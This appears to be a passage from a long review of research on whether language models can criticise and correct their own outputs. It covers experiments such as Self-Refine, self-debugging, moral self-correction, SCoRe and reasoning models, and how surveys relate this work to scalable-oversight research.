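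According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI added supervised fine-tuning to this base to make text-davinci-002, using human-written demonstrations and high-scoring model outputs. For text-davinci-003, OpenAI used RLHF, with human feedback that Scale supplied. OpenAI says it also trained ChatGPT with RLHF.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, Leike cautioned against expecting too much from RLHF, saying that text-davinci-003 got higher ratings from people "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model. If he was right, RLHF may have made it easier to prompt a model for a critique, but the model already had the knowledge it needed to write one.

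### Why Vicuna failed

Madaan and colleagues write that Self-Refine requires a model with "sufficient few-shot modeling or instruction-following abilities". A base model could therefore qualify if it is good at imitating worked examples, even if it is not good at following instructions. They used few-shot prompts for every model, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, so their main experiments never tested whether instructions alone would be enough.

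Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, could write first drafts but did not reliably produce feedback in the required format. Even when Madaan and colleagues supplied the feedback, in some cases from an oracle that identified the errors, Vicuna often repeated the same output or made up a conversation instead of rewriting its draft.

Vicuna's failure does not show that the loop needs RLHF. Its developers had fine-tuned Meta's Llama on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so Vicuna had learned to imitate a model trained with RLHF. Vicuna also differed from OpenAI's models in its underlying model and original training data, and probably in size. Any of these differences could explain the failure.

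Madaan and colleagues suggest that training on conversations prepared Vicuna less well for few-shot tasks than training on instructions would have. The made-up conversations fit this explanation, which attributes the problem to the wrong kind of tuning rather than too little of it. A fair test would give the same prompts to the original Llama, which has the same size and initial training.

### Varying size and human feedback together

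Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic came closest to separating the effects of scale and RLHF in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). They trained models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same human feedback. They saved each model after 50 and 100 steps of RLHF, then every 100 steps up to 1,000, which gave them 88 versions to compare.

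"The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models" used three tests to find out whether a model would avoid bias if told to. The first, BBQ, uses questions that invite a stereotype. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model has to say which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. In the second test, Winogender, the model chooses a pronoun for someone identified by occupation, as in a sentence about a nurse's shift. In the third, a law professor asks whether to admit a student, and the researchers change only the student's race.

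Each question came in three forms: on its own, with a request to be fair, and with that request plus a prompt to first write out how to answer without bias. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can apply a principle when asked, an ability that constitutional revision needs. It doesn't test a loop of criticism and rewriting, because the model never revises a draft.

Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges at 22 billion parameters, but the evidence for that threshold is uneven. On BBQ, smaller models showed almost no bias without the request, so it had little to correct. The admissions test has a similar problem below 52 billion parameters. Winogender gives clearer evidence. Without the request, the pronouns chosen by models of every size had a correlation of about 0.6 with real employment figures, and the request reduced that correlation only in models of 22 billion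 parameters or more.

The effect of RLHF also depended on the test:

- **BBQ:** At 175 billion parameters, the request cut the bias score by about 43%, and by about 84% when the model also reasoned in writing. More RLHF lowered bias in every condition, most of all when the model got the plain request.
- **Winogender:** More RLHF had no clear effect at any size. The largest model could already follow the request after 50 steps.
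- **Admissions:** After 50 steps, the largest model was about 15 points less likely to admit Black students than white ones, even when asked to be fair. It treated them equally at about 600 steps. By 1,000 steps it favoured Black students by about 10 points.

The admissions result is the best evidence in this literature that RLHF matters, since the model's size and the request stayed the same and only the amount of RLHF changed. But every model had at least 50 steps of RLHF, so the study can't show what a base model would do. It also can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning, because RLHF also teaches models to follow requests.

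One result suggests that a base model can do some of this. Ganguli and colleagues note that Chenglei Si and co-authors reduced bias on BBQ in 2022 by prompting code-davinci-002, although their prompt was more specific to that benchmark. Timo Schick and colleagues had also found that GPT-2 and T5, two older models without RLHF, could recognise bias and toxicity in their own text, and that larger versions did so more accurately.

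### Loops that ran without human feedback

Codex gained about as much from self-debugging as GPT-4 did when both could run tests, but those gains could come mostly from the tests. A better comparison here is the runs in which the model had to judge its own program without executing any code. The table shows the results from *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, using whichever kind of feedback worked best.

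| Task, without running any code | Codex (base model) | GPT-3.5 (RLHF) | GPT-4 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder | 80.4 → 83.9 | 89.1 → 89.1 | 77.3 → 78.4 |
| MBPP | 61.4 → 66.2 | 67.6 → 69.2 | 72.8 → 76.4 |

Codex gained the most on both tasks. Having more errors left to fix doesn't explain this, since GPT-4 started lower on TransCoder and gained only 1.1 points. Chen and colleagues report that both RLHF models were overconfident about their first programs. They also suggest that GPT-4 was worse at following the examples in the prompt because OpenAI had tuned it to work without them. If so, training a model to follow requests without examples may make it worse at refining its work when the method is taught through examples.

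The examples helped Codex a lot. Its score on MBPP fell from 61.4 to 57.6 when the prompt only asked for a verdict. The score rose to 64.4 when the prompt also showed how to explain the program, and to 66.2 when it showed how to trace the program line by line. The two RLHF models scored nearly the same with all three prompts. Constitutional revision had relied on worked examples in a similar way.

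StarCoder, the other model without such training, gained about six points on each of the two tasks with tests. It is only slightly larger than Vicuna, which couldn't use feedback at all. So a model of that size can refine its output in some settings, though a failed test is a much clearer signal than a comment on prose. Self-Refine also improved Codex, by up to 13 points on code.

All of this evidence concerns code, and Codex was trained on an enormous amount of it, so a base model may not criticise a conversation or a sentimental review equally well. Still, Chen and colleagues describe prompted critique as a promising ability of "RLHF-trained models", citing *Constitutional AI*, Reflexion and Self-Refine, although their own best examples of self-judgement came from a model without RLHF.

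### Telling the three explanations apart

A comparison can separate scale, instruction tuning and RLHF only if it changes one of them and keeps the others fixed. Few do.

| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna and OpenAI's models, in Self-Refine | Nearly everything | Vicuna fails |
| Codex and GPT-4, in self-debugging | Size, tuning and training data | Codex gains more when no code runs |
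| GPT-3 and InstructGPT of the same estimated size, by Scheurer and colleagues | Tuning | No clear difference in following feedback |
| One size at different RLHF steps, by Ganguli and colleagues | Amount of RLHF | Helps on two tests out of three |
| Different sizes at the same RLHF step, by Ganguli and colleagues | Size | On Winogender, the request works from 22 billion parameters |

Scheurer and colleagues' comparison, in which models removed specified words from a sentence, is probably better evidence about instruction tuning than about RLHF. The InstructGPT models that OpenAI sold at the time had been trained on demonstrations and highly rated outputs, without reinforcement learning. Deleting three words also requires no judgement about what is wrong with a text.

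OpenAI's models allowed a better experiment. The base model code-davinci-002 has an instruction-tuned descendant, text-davinci-002, and a further descendant trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003. Comparing the first two on the same prompts and tasks would estimate the value of instruction tuning, and comparing the last two would estimate the value of RLHF. The estimates would be rough, since OpenAI may also have changed the training data between versions. Self-Refine used code-davinci-002 only on code, and it used text-davinci-003 but not text-davinci-002.

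### What newer models add

Later studies suggest that scale matters. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that most self-correction methods made their large gains on advanced closed models or on open models with more than 70 billion parameters, and that medium-sized open models need further fine-tuning. The largest models also tend to be the ones whose developers spent the most on tuning, so the effects of scale and tuning are again hard to separate.

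Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, lowered Ganguli's threshold from 22 billion parameters to 3.8 billion. They ran similar bias tests on seven open models. The two smallest could not answer in the right format, and the next smallest, with one billion parameters, got worse when asked to be fair. Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, improved, and on BBQ it beat Llama 2 models up to eighteen times its size. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its safety training. They acknowledge that no open models shared one design and training procedure across that range of sizes, so Phi-3's advantage could also come from its unusual training data.

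The details of a model's tuning also matter. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports self-correction rates of 5.3% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 37.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any special training. The models are almost the same size and both are instruction-tuned, so neither property explains the sevenfold difference. A high rate isn't necessarily good, since some models reasoned better after training that made them correct themselves less often.

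Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found that ordinary tuning can leave an ability unused. He planted the same mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The "blind spot" compares how often the model reached the right answer in each case:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{mistake in its own reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{mistake in the user's message})}$$

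A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. Prompted self-refinement may partly avoid this blind spot, because it presents the draft as a finished text to review instead of asking the model to interrupt itself.

Tsui traced the blind spot to supervised tuning examples, which almost never show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76.0% and adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3%, and neither remedy involves human preferences.

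*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) is more doubtful about supervised tuning and argues that reinforcement learning does more. It cites an experiment by Kang and colleagues, who varied the share of successful corrections in the training data from none to all. The chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one rose from 5.0% to 5.3% for Llama 3.1-8B and fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. This is compatible with Tsui's result, because he planted mistakes that the models could often fix when a user made them. When he took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

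## Do models improve their answers without outside feedback?

When the models of 2023 criticised and rewrote their own answers to reasoning problems, they mostly scored about the same or worse, unless a test, a tool or the correct answer showed them which answers were wrong. Some models have since learned to correct themselves through reinforcement learning, but extra rounds of prompted criticism can still lower the scores of strong reasoning models.

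Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind began by asking why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the correct answer the first time. Two of the seven researchers, Xinyun Chen and Denny Zhou, had published the self-debugging method six months earlier, so they had already seen a refinement loop work when guided by test results.

### With and without the correct answer

Huang and colleagues mostly reused the prompts of Kim and colleagues and of Reflexion. The model answers, reviews its answer and answers again, for at most two rounds. The researchers first repeated the earlier set-up, in which the loop stops once the answer matches the correct one. Then they removed that signal, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

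| Model and problems | First answer | Loop stops at the correct answer | Loop without that signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The HotPotQA scores cover only 100 questions, and GPT-4's other scores cover 200 each, so the small differences mean little. But every score rose with the signal and fell without it.

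GPT-3.5 did worst on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Huang and colleagues point out that the test's wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems with its answer can push it towards one of them. The stopping signal also helps more on such a test, because it rules out an option each time the model chooses wrongly.

The algebra applied earlier to Kim and colleagues' results gives a rough estimate that GPT-3.5 changed about 13% of its correct answers to wrong ones on GSM8K and about 63% on CommonsenseQA.

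GPT-3.5 could sometimes find its own mistakes. In one problem, Christina has invited 16 people and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave nine bags, or $18. On review it noticed that it had counted the absences twice and corrected the total to $24. But on GSM8K it kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and when a revision changed whether the answer was correct, it more often made a right answer wrong.

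To test whether the wording of the prompt was to blame, Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and on Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, including one saying that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. None of them improved on the first answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo with its best prompt got one fewer question right out of 200. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds, depending on the wording.

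Their explanation is that a well-trained model's first answer is already close to the best it can do with the question as posed. A request for criticism adds text that doesn't help solve the problem and may steer the model away from a good answer.

### Voting and better first prompts

Huang and colleagues also compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, with self-consistency, which samples separate answers and takes the most common one. They ran the debate with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K and allowed both methods the same number of model responses. Multi-agent debate shares its name with the 2018 oversight proposal but leaves out the human judge.

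| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate beat a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but counting votes did better still. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate works as a roundabout way of voting. The experiment doesn't test a single model revising its own draft. Self-revision had already scored below a single answer on these problems, so a tougher comparison would add little.

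They then re-examined one of Self-Refine's best results, on writing text that includes 20 to 30 given words. Madaan and colleagues had reported that ChatGPT's score rose from 44% to 67% with the loop. But their first prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include *all* the words. That requirement was made clear only in the feedback step.

Huang and colleagues ran the original prompts on a newer version of GPT-3.5, which scored 53.0% before Self-Refine's loop and 61.1% after it. When they added an explicit instruction to include every word, the first draft alone scored 81.8%, and running the loop on that draft lowered the score to 75.1%. The added instruction improved the score more than the loop's six further calls to the model. Although missing words are easy to spot, rewriting a text to add them can evidently lose others.

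### GPT-4 as a checker of plans and colourings

Two studies from Arizona State University, also from October 2023, directly tested whether a model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Valmeekam and colleagues used Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. One copy of GPT-4 proposed a plan, and another either approved it or explained what was wrong, for up to 15 rounds. VAL, a program that can determine with certainty whether a plan works, provided the true verdict.

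GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems in one pass, 55 with itself as critic, and 88 with VAL as critic. Valmeekam and colleagues note that the improvement from 40 to 55 may come from having more attempts rather than from self-criticism.

The critic approved 54 of the 55 final plans that worked and 38 of the 45 that didn't, so its approval was very weak evidence that a plan would work.

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, found the opposite error in the same model. They tested it on graph colouring, which means assigning a colour to each point in a network so that no two connected points share one. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 problems in a single attempt but only 1 after criticising its own answers.

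A correct colouring appeared at some stage in 40 of the 100 runs, but GPT-4 never recognised one. In 39 of those runs it rejected the correct answer because it wrongly claimed that two points of the same colour were connected. In the other run, the correct colouring came in the last round, too late for GPT-4 to assess it. In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted only two of 100 correct colourings.

The model approved nearly everything in one task and rejected nearly everything in the other, so a simple adjustment for over-confidence would not have fixed both.

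The result is surprising because checking a colouring is much easier than finding one. A program only has to compare the two ends of each connection, and the problems had 24 connections on average. Both groups suspect that much of the optimism about self-criticism rests on this idea from computer science. They argue that it need not apply to a language model, which in their view retrieves likely text instead of running the check.

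#### Did the content of the criticism matter?

When Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a reliable checker, about 40 of the 100 answers were correct. The score did not change significantly whether the feedback was only that the colouring was wrong, one specific clash or a list of every clash. They also solved 40% of the problems without the loop, by sampling 15 separate colourings for each and using the checker to pick out any correct one.

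In planning, more detailed feedback may have helped a little. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when VAL reported only whether the plan was valid, and 43 when it also identified the first error. Listing every error did not help further. Valmeekam and colleagues call the effect of the extra detail minimal, but a difference of six problems out of 50 is too small to show whether it helped.

### What would count as a fair test?

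By 2024, the literature contained both successes and failures under the name of self-correction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed work up to May of that year. They argue that researchers had been testing three different claims without saying which:

- **The model can improve its best first answer unaided.** The correction step may use no outside information, and the first prompt must be as good as the later ones.
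- **The model can improve its best first answer with outside help.** The first answer should also get that help wherever possible.
- **The loop gives better final answers than other methods.** The first answer can be weak, but the rival methods must be strong and use similar amounts of computation.

None of the three tests allows the correct answer as a signal, which rules out Kim and colleagues' main results on reasoning problems and Reflexion's results on HotPotQA. Self-Refine fails the first test because, as Kamoi and colleagues found, some of its first prompts were vague or even wrong, with mislabeled worked examples, while its feedback prompts described the task properly.

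*RARR* fails the second test because it searched the web only after writing its answer, although it could have searched before. Self-debugging passes because a model cannot easily run a program before writing it.

After these exclusions, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone had led a model to correct its answers on general tasks. Self-refinement loops worked when they had reliable outside feedback, or when developers had fine-tuned the model for the purpose, often on 100,000 examples or more. In both cases, the hard part was producing good feedback, which models could usually act on.

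They apply the same standard to *Constitutional AI*, because nobody had asked the model to avoid harm in its first draft. This is a fair objection to citing the paper as proof of self-correction. But Bai and colleagues were making training data. They didn't claim that four rounds of rewriting would beat a model given the principles at the start, and they didn't test it.

#### The case for the loop

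Even sceptics allow some exceptions. Huang and colleagues accept that models can improve the style or safety of a response, because models are better at judging whether a text is inappropriate than whether an argument is sound. Kamoi and colleagues add tasks that can be split into parts. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question, which is easier than producing a correct list.

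Weak first prompts also have a practical defence. People rarely write down everything they want, and a standard request to review a draft for tone, clarity and missing points can supply what they forgot. The final text is then better for the user, which supports the third claim but not the first, since the improvement comes from instructions the model didn't have when it wrote the first draft.

Negative studies can be unfair too. Kamoi and colleagues ask researchers who report a failure to use strong prompts for the correction step, and note that most studies, including Huang's, had used simple ones. The dispute has continued. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (June 2024) makes the claim in its title, and *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) makes a similar claim for planning and cites the Blocksworld study.

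### Teaching a model to correct itself

The correct answer may be available during training even if it isn't when people use the model. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a method that uses the answer during training. The model attempts a problem twice, and between attempts it receives a fixed instruction saying that there might be an error and asking it to correct the solution if so. An automatic check against the known answer determines the reward during training, but the model gets no such signal afterwards.

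Ordinary training didn't work well. Models trained on examples of successful corrections often stopped changing their answers, because a model can score well by giving a good first answer and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", and it also appeared in standard reinforcement learning.

SCoRe deals with this in two stages. In the first, training improves the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's, so that the two don't merge. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

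$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,\big(r_2 - r_1\big)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, turning a wrong answer into a right one adds 2 points, turning a right answer into a wrong one subtracts 2, and repeating the first answer adds nothing.

The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the test was 500 problems from a set of competition maths questions called MATH:

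| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine, by prompting | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Training on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The paired training is a one-model version of Welleck's corrector. The 15.6% improvement in SCoRe's abstract refers to the change in accuracy between the first and second attempts, which went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Most of that improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, as the share of answers changed this way fell by 14.4 points.

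On HumanEval programming problems, the trained Gemini 1.0 Pro improved more between attempts, from 52.4% to 64.6%. The untrained model also improved, by 3 points, so self-correction without training doesn't always fail.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with extra sampling, allowing 32 solutions per maths problem for each. Taking a majority vote over 32 separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 first attempts and 16 corrections, then voting, raised it by 10.5 points. Revision gave the larger gain in this test only after the model had been trained to revise.

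#### Why a small rate of damage matters

Repeated rounds make the balance between repair and damage more important. In the notation used for Kim and colleagues' results, each round corrects a share $f$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $b$ of the right ones, so the share of correct answers after $t$ rounds, $a_t$, follows the rule

$$a_{t+1} = a_t(1-b) + (1-a_t)f.$$

If the two rates stay the same, the score approaches a limit that doesn't depend on where it started:

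$$a_\infty = \frac{f}{f+b}$$

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived this result in different notation. It fit the scores of eight models from 2023 and 2024 well over five rounds. Each round only asked the question again, without requesting criticism, so the fit doesn't show that written criticism helps.

Kumar and colleagues found that before SCoRe training, Gemini corrected about 10% of its wrong answers in a round and made 30% of its right ones wrong. The formula implies that repeated rounds would eventually lower its accuracy to about 24%. After training, the rates were 14.5% and 2.3%, and the formula gives a limit of about 86%. These limits are extrapolations, since Kumar and colleagues trained for a single round of correction, and later rounds may work less well.

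With a perfect checker, such as Reflexion's success signal, $b$ is zero and the limit is 100% as long as $f$ is above zero.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to Kamoi and colleagues, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Tsui cites the model's training, which used rewards based on known answers, as a case where reinforcement learning produced self-correction. Such models correct themselves within one long stretch of reasoning, without separate prompts for criticism and rewriting.

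Tsui found traces of the difference in training data. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "However". In five widely used sets of ordinary fine-tuning examples, the typical example contained none. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because reasoning texts are much longer and "However" doesn't always signal a correction. But when Tsui planted an error in the replies of several reasoning models, they most often continued with one of these words.

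Models without this training varied too. Tsui measured a blind spot of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both below the average for the open models.

#### Adding a loop to a reasoning model

If a model already checks its work, another round of criticism may find few remaining errors. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this, along with their own method, Self-Thought, on making 24 from four numbers, sorting words, finding a checkmate in one move, and solving the 2024 and 2025 problems from a difficult American maths contest. The table gives average accuracy after a single round.

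| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 34% | 51% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 73% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 69% | 61% | 55% | 72% |

With Self-Refine, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell most on the game of 24, from 84.7% to 52.0%. It corrected 5.1% of the answers and changed 37.8% from right to wrong. Kamoi and colleagues had called this game an easy case for self-correction, because anyone can check whether a sum comes to 24. GPT-4o improved as they predicted, from 17.3% to 33.7%. Evidently, a model can fail to check an answer properly even when checking it is easy.

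R1's losses weren't uniform. On the 2025 contest problems, it rose from 63.3% to 70.0% with Self-Refine.

Self-Thought is the best recent evidence that models can improve their answers through prompting alone. The model writes an abstract description of the task, with its variables and constraints, instead of criticising its draft. It then solves the problem again with that description in the prompt. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on word sorting from 55% to 100%. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, though, the first attempt should also have had the description. The description depends mostly on the question, so the model could write it before answering, and the gain may come from stating the problem better rather than from correcting a mistake.

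All of these models have newer successors, so scores for GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 show little about what a model can do in late 2026. But the results for R1 and o3-mini show that training a model to correct itself is different from prompting it to do so.

### Which failures had oversight research anticipated?

Program repair had avoided this difficulty because its loops always had a compiler or a set of tests to decide when to stop. Stechly and colleagues' last experiment, in which a reliable checker picks from separate attempts, applies program repair's generate-and-validate method to graph colouring. A loop modelled on repair but without a checker lacked the part most responsible for repair's results. Studies that held compute equal had already found that the benefits of self-repair were modest even with tests.

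Oversight researchers, by contrast, had considered that the critic might be unreliable. In 2018, Irving and colleagues warned that a reported flaw may be bogus, so they let the other side of the debate answer it before a judge. GPT-4 made this kind of error in graph colouring when it reported clashes that did not exist. A person with the list of connections could have dismissed each one in seconds.

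Saunders and colleagues had anticipated two more of the problems. Their system could keep the original summary instead of a worse rewrite, and they compared refinement with best-of-n 16 months before Huang and colleagues asked for such comparisons.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers from smaller models, but that as models grew, their ability to check answers improved faster than their ability to produce them. A reader in 2022 could reasonably have expected a model as capable as GPT-4 to judge its own reasoning well.

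Saunders and colleagues measured a gap between noticing a flaw and explaining it, but that gap doesn't predict the failures of 2023 either. In planning and colouring, GPT-4 couldn't reliably notice whether anything was wrong. Self-Refine's maths results had shown the same weakness.

Kamoi and colleagues trace the assumption that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them to the critique paper. But the model in that paper had learned to recognise errors from tens of thousands of human judgements, while the prompted loops used neither that training nor a human reader. SCoRe restored the training but used known answers instead of human labels. It also had the model rewrite its answer directly, without a written critique. Saunders and colleagues had found that this worked about as well when only the quality of the final answer mattered.

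## How have later papers assigned the credit?

One early reader of Reflexion, a machine learning researcher, traced the idea's ancestry and posted the result online on 26 March 2023, six days after the paper came out. He had heard of Reflexion the day before and wondered whether a model could correct itself without outside feedback. He asked GPT-4 for a poem that did not rhyme and got one that did. When he asked whether the poem met the assignment, GPT-4 apologised and wrote another with fewer rhymes. GPT-3.5 and Claude answered that their rhyming poems were fine.

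He then turned to related ideas, citing earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that models can check their own samples. He thought this work had led to Constitutional AI. He included the prompt "Let's think step by step", with the caveat that it gives a model no way to go back and fix an error. He also listed older methods from reinforcement learning and robotics, such as actor-critic training, in which one component proposes actions and another scores them, and planners that improve a first guess by predicting its consequences. He thought that an agent that criticises its own decisions was an old idea that people keep reimplementing.

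He described OpenAI's critique work as a way to reduce the work of human raters, and thought self-reflection went further by using the critique to improve the output without a person. But Saunders and colleagues had already done this nine months earlier, when their model used its own critiques to rewrite its summaries. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's title and OpenAI's announcement are both about helping people.

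He had also read *Constitutional AI* and admitted that it made no sense to him at first, because he couldn't see how a model could improve by training on its own revisions, with no new data from people or the world. Reflexion led him to try the technique, and he then explained both methods by the principle that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. His case shows that someone could know the oversight work and still pick up the general technique elsewhere, though one reader's account can't show how the inventors of these methods got their ideas.

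### Family trees in the surveys

Surveys of the field began to appear that summer. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) covered methods up to August 2023. Kamoi and colleagues published another survey in June 2024. Liang, Song and colleagues tried to bring the many methods with "self" in their names under one theory (*Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, 2024). *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) includes self-refinement among the ways models improve code.

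| Survey | Where the idea comes from | Place of the critique paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | People learning by trial and error; post-editing of translations | One of many methods that use external feedback |
| Kamoi and colleagues | The hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them | Source of that hypothesis, and an example of a fine-tuned method |
| Liang and colleagues | Human thinking; the idea that "all tasks are generation tasks" | Beside Self-Refine and Reflexion, as "verbal critiquing" |
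| *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* | The way people revise their work | Not named in its account of self-refinement |

Only Kamoi and colleagues treat oversight research as anything like a predecessor of self-refinement. The surveys by Pan and Liang treat it as a related, parallel line of work, and the account of vibe coding (writing software by describing it to a model) does not mention it.

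Pan and colleagues divide a self-correcting system into a model that writes the draft, a critic, and a rewriting step, which they compare to a patient, a doctor, and a treatment. They sort methods by when the correction happens, so Constitutional AI goes under correction during training and Self-Refine goes under correction after an answer. They accurately describe Constitutional AI as critique, revision and then supervised learning, but a reader would have to compare entries in different tables to notice that its loop is nearly identical to Self-Refine's.

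The critique paper is in the same table as Self-Refine but under external feedback, with "LLMs + Human" as the source. This classification fits the human critiques the model learned from and the people who read its output, but not the experiment in which the model rewrote its own summaries.

Pan and colleagues find "deep roots" for correcting a finished output only in machine translation. This is right as a history of the general concept, and they cite prompted post-editing of translations as its recent continuation. But it isn't evidence that Self-Refine came from machine translation, because they were sorting methods by their features, and one field can independently invent a feature that already exists in another.

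Debate gets similar treatment. Pan and colleagues describe arguments between several copies of a model as inspired by collaborative intelligence and begin with a 2023 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues. Their section on debate doesn't mention the 2018 proposal to use debate for AI oversight.

Kamoi and colleagues give more credit but divide it oddly. The first sentence of their introduction cites *Constitutional AI* and Self-Refine together as examples of self-correction, and their section on prompting begins with *Constitutional AI*. Yet they cite Self-Refine, Reflexion and the method of Kim and colleagues as methods that write out feedback, and both oversight papers as methods that rewrite directly. Both oversight papers had tested both kinds, and in *Constitutional AI* direct rewriting was only the control.

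Liang and colleagues place the critique paper among works that "let LLMs offer critiques" and Self-Refine and Reflexion among those that "let LLMs refine the text". They treat the two groups as related and trace both to the idea that any task can be recast as generating text, which is too broad to test as a claim about history. They are more definite about a narrower technique, crediting Kadavath and colleagues with first proposing that a model judge whether its own answer is true.

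### Two families of critics, or one?

By 2025, several groups were training models specifically to write critiques, and their introductions had to say which tradition they belonged to. They disagreed.

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) dates self-correction in language models to 2023, which leaves out both 2022 oversight papers. It treats critics, specialised models that give feedback to other models, as a separate subject, and traces critics in mathematics mostly to reward models. Its own method trains a model to criticise solutions, but the trained model then answers new questions directly, without critique or rewriting.

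*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also separates the two, but divides them differently. It groups Self-Refine and Reflexion with the 2018 debate proposal under self-improvement, and puts the critique paper by Saunders and colleagues under trained critics, citing it for scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues designed debate to help a person judge answers, so this grouping separates two oversight projects with the same purpose and places debate with methods that have no human judge.

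*DeepCritic* (2025) merges the families. Its introduction presents critics as a route to scalable oversight because their critiques "help the LLM generator refine its outputs", and looks forward to automatic supervision. In the work of Saunders and colleagues, a person read the critique, and refinement was mainly a check on the critique's quality. *DeepCritic* makes refinement the purpose of the critique, and its description includes no human reader.

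*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) stretches the term "scalable oversight" in another way. It aims to improve the critiques of the most capable models, for which no stronger supervisor exists. The model studies a correct reference solution, uses it to criticise a student's solution, then checks its own critique. Critiques that pass the check become training data. The paper argues that this counts as scalable oversight because nobody has to supply correct critiques. But somebody still has to supply correct answers, and oversight research began with tasks for which people may not have them. The definition doesn't settle the difficult question of whether critics trained on problems with known answers remain reliable on other problems.

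### What oversight research took back

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI's own oversight team, gives the clearest statement that the families are separate, describing "two distinct lines of past work". Self-correction uses extra computation to improve the model's final answer, while scalable oversight seeks to improve a human judge's ability to assess the answer, not the model's capability.

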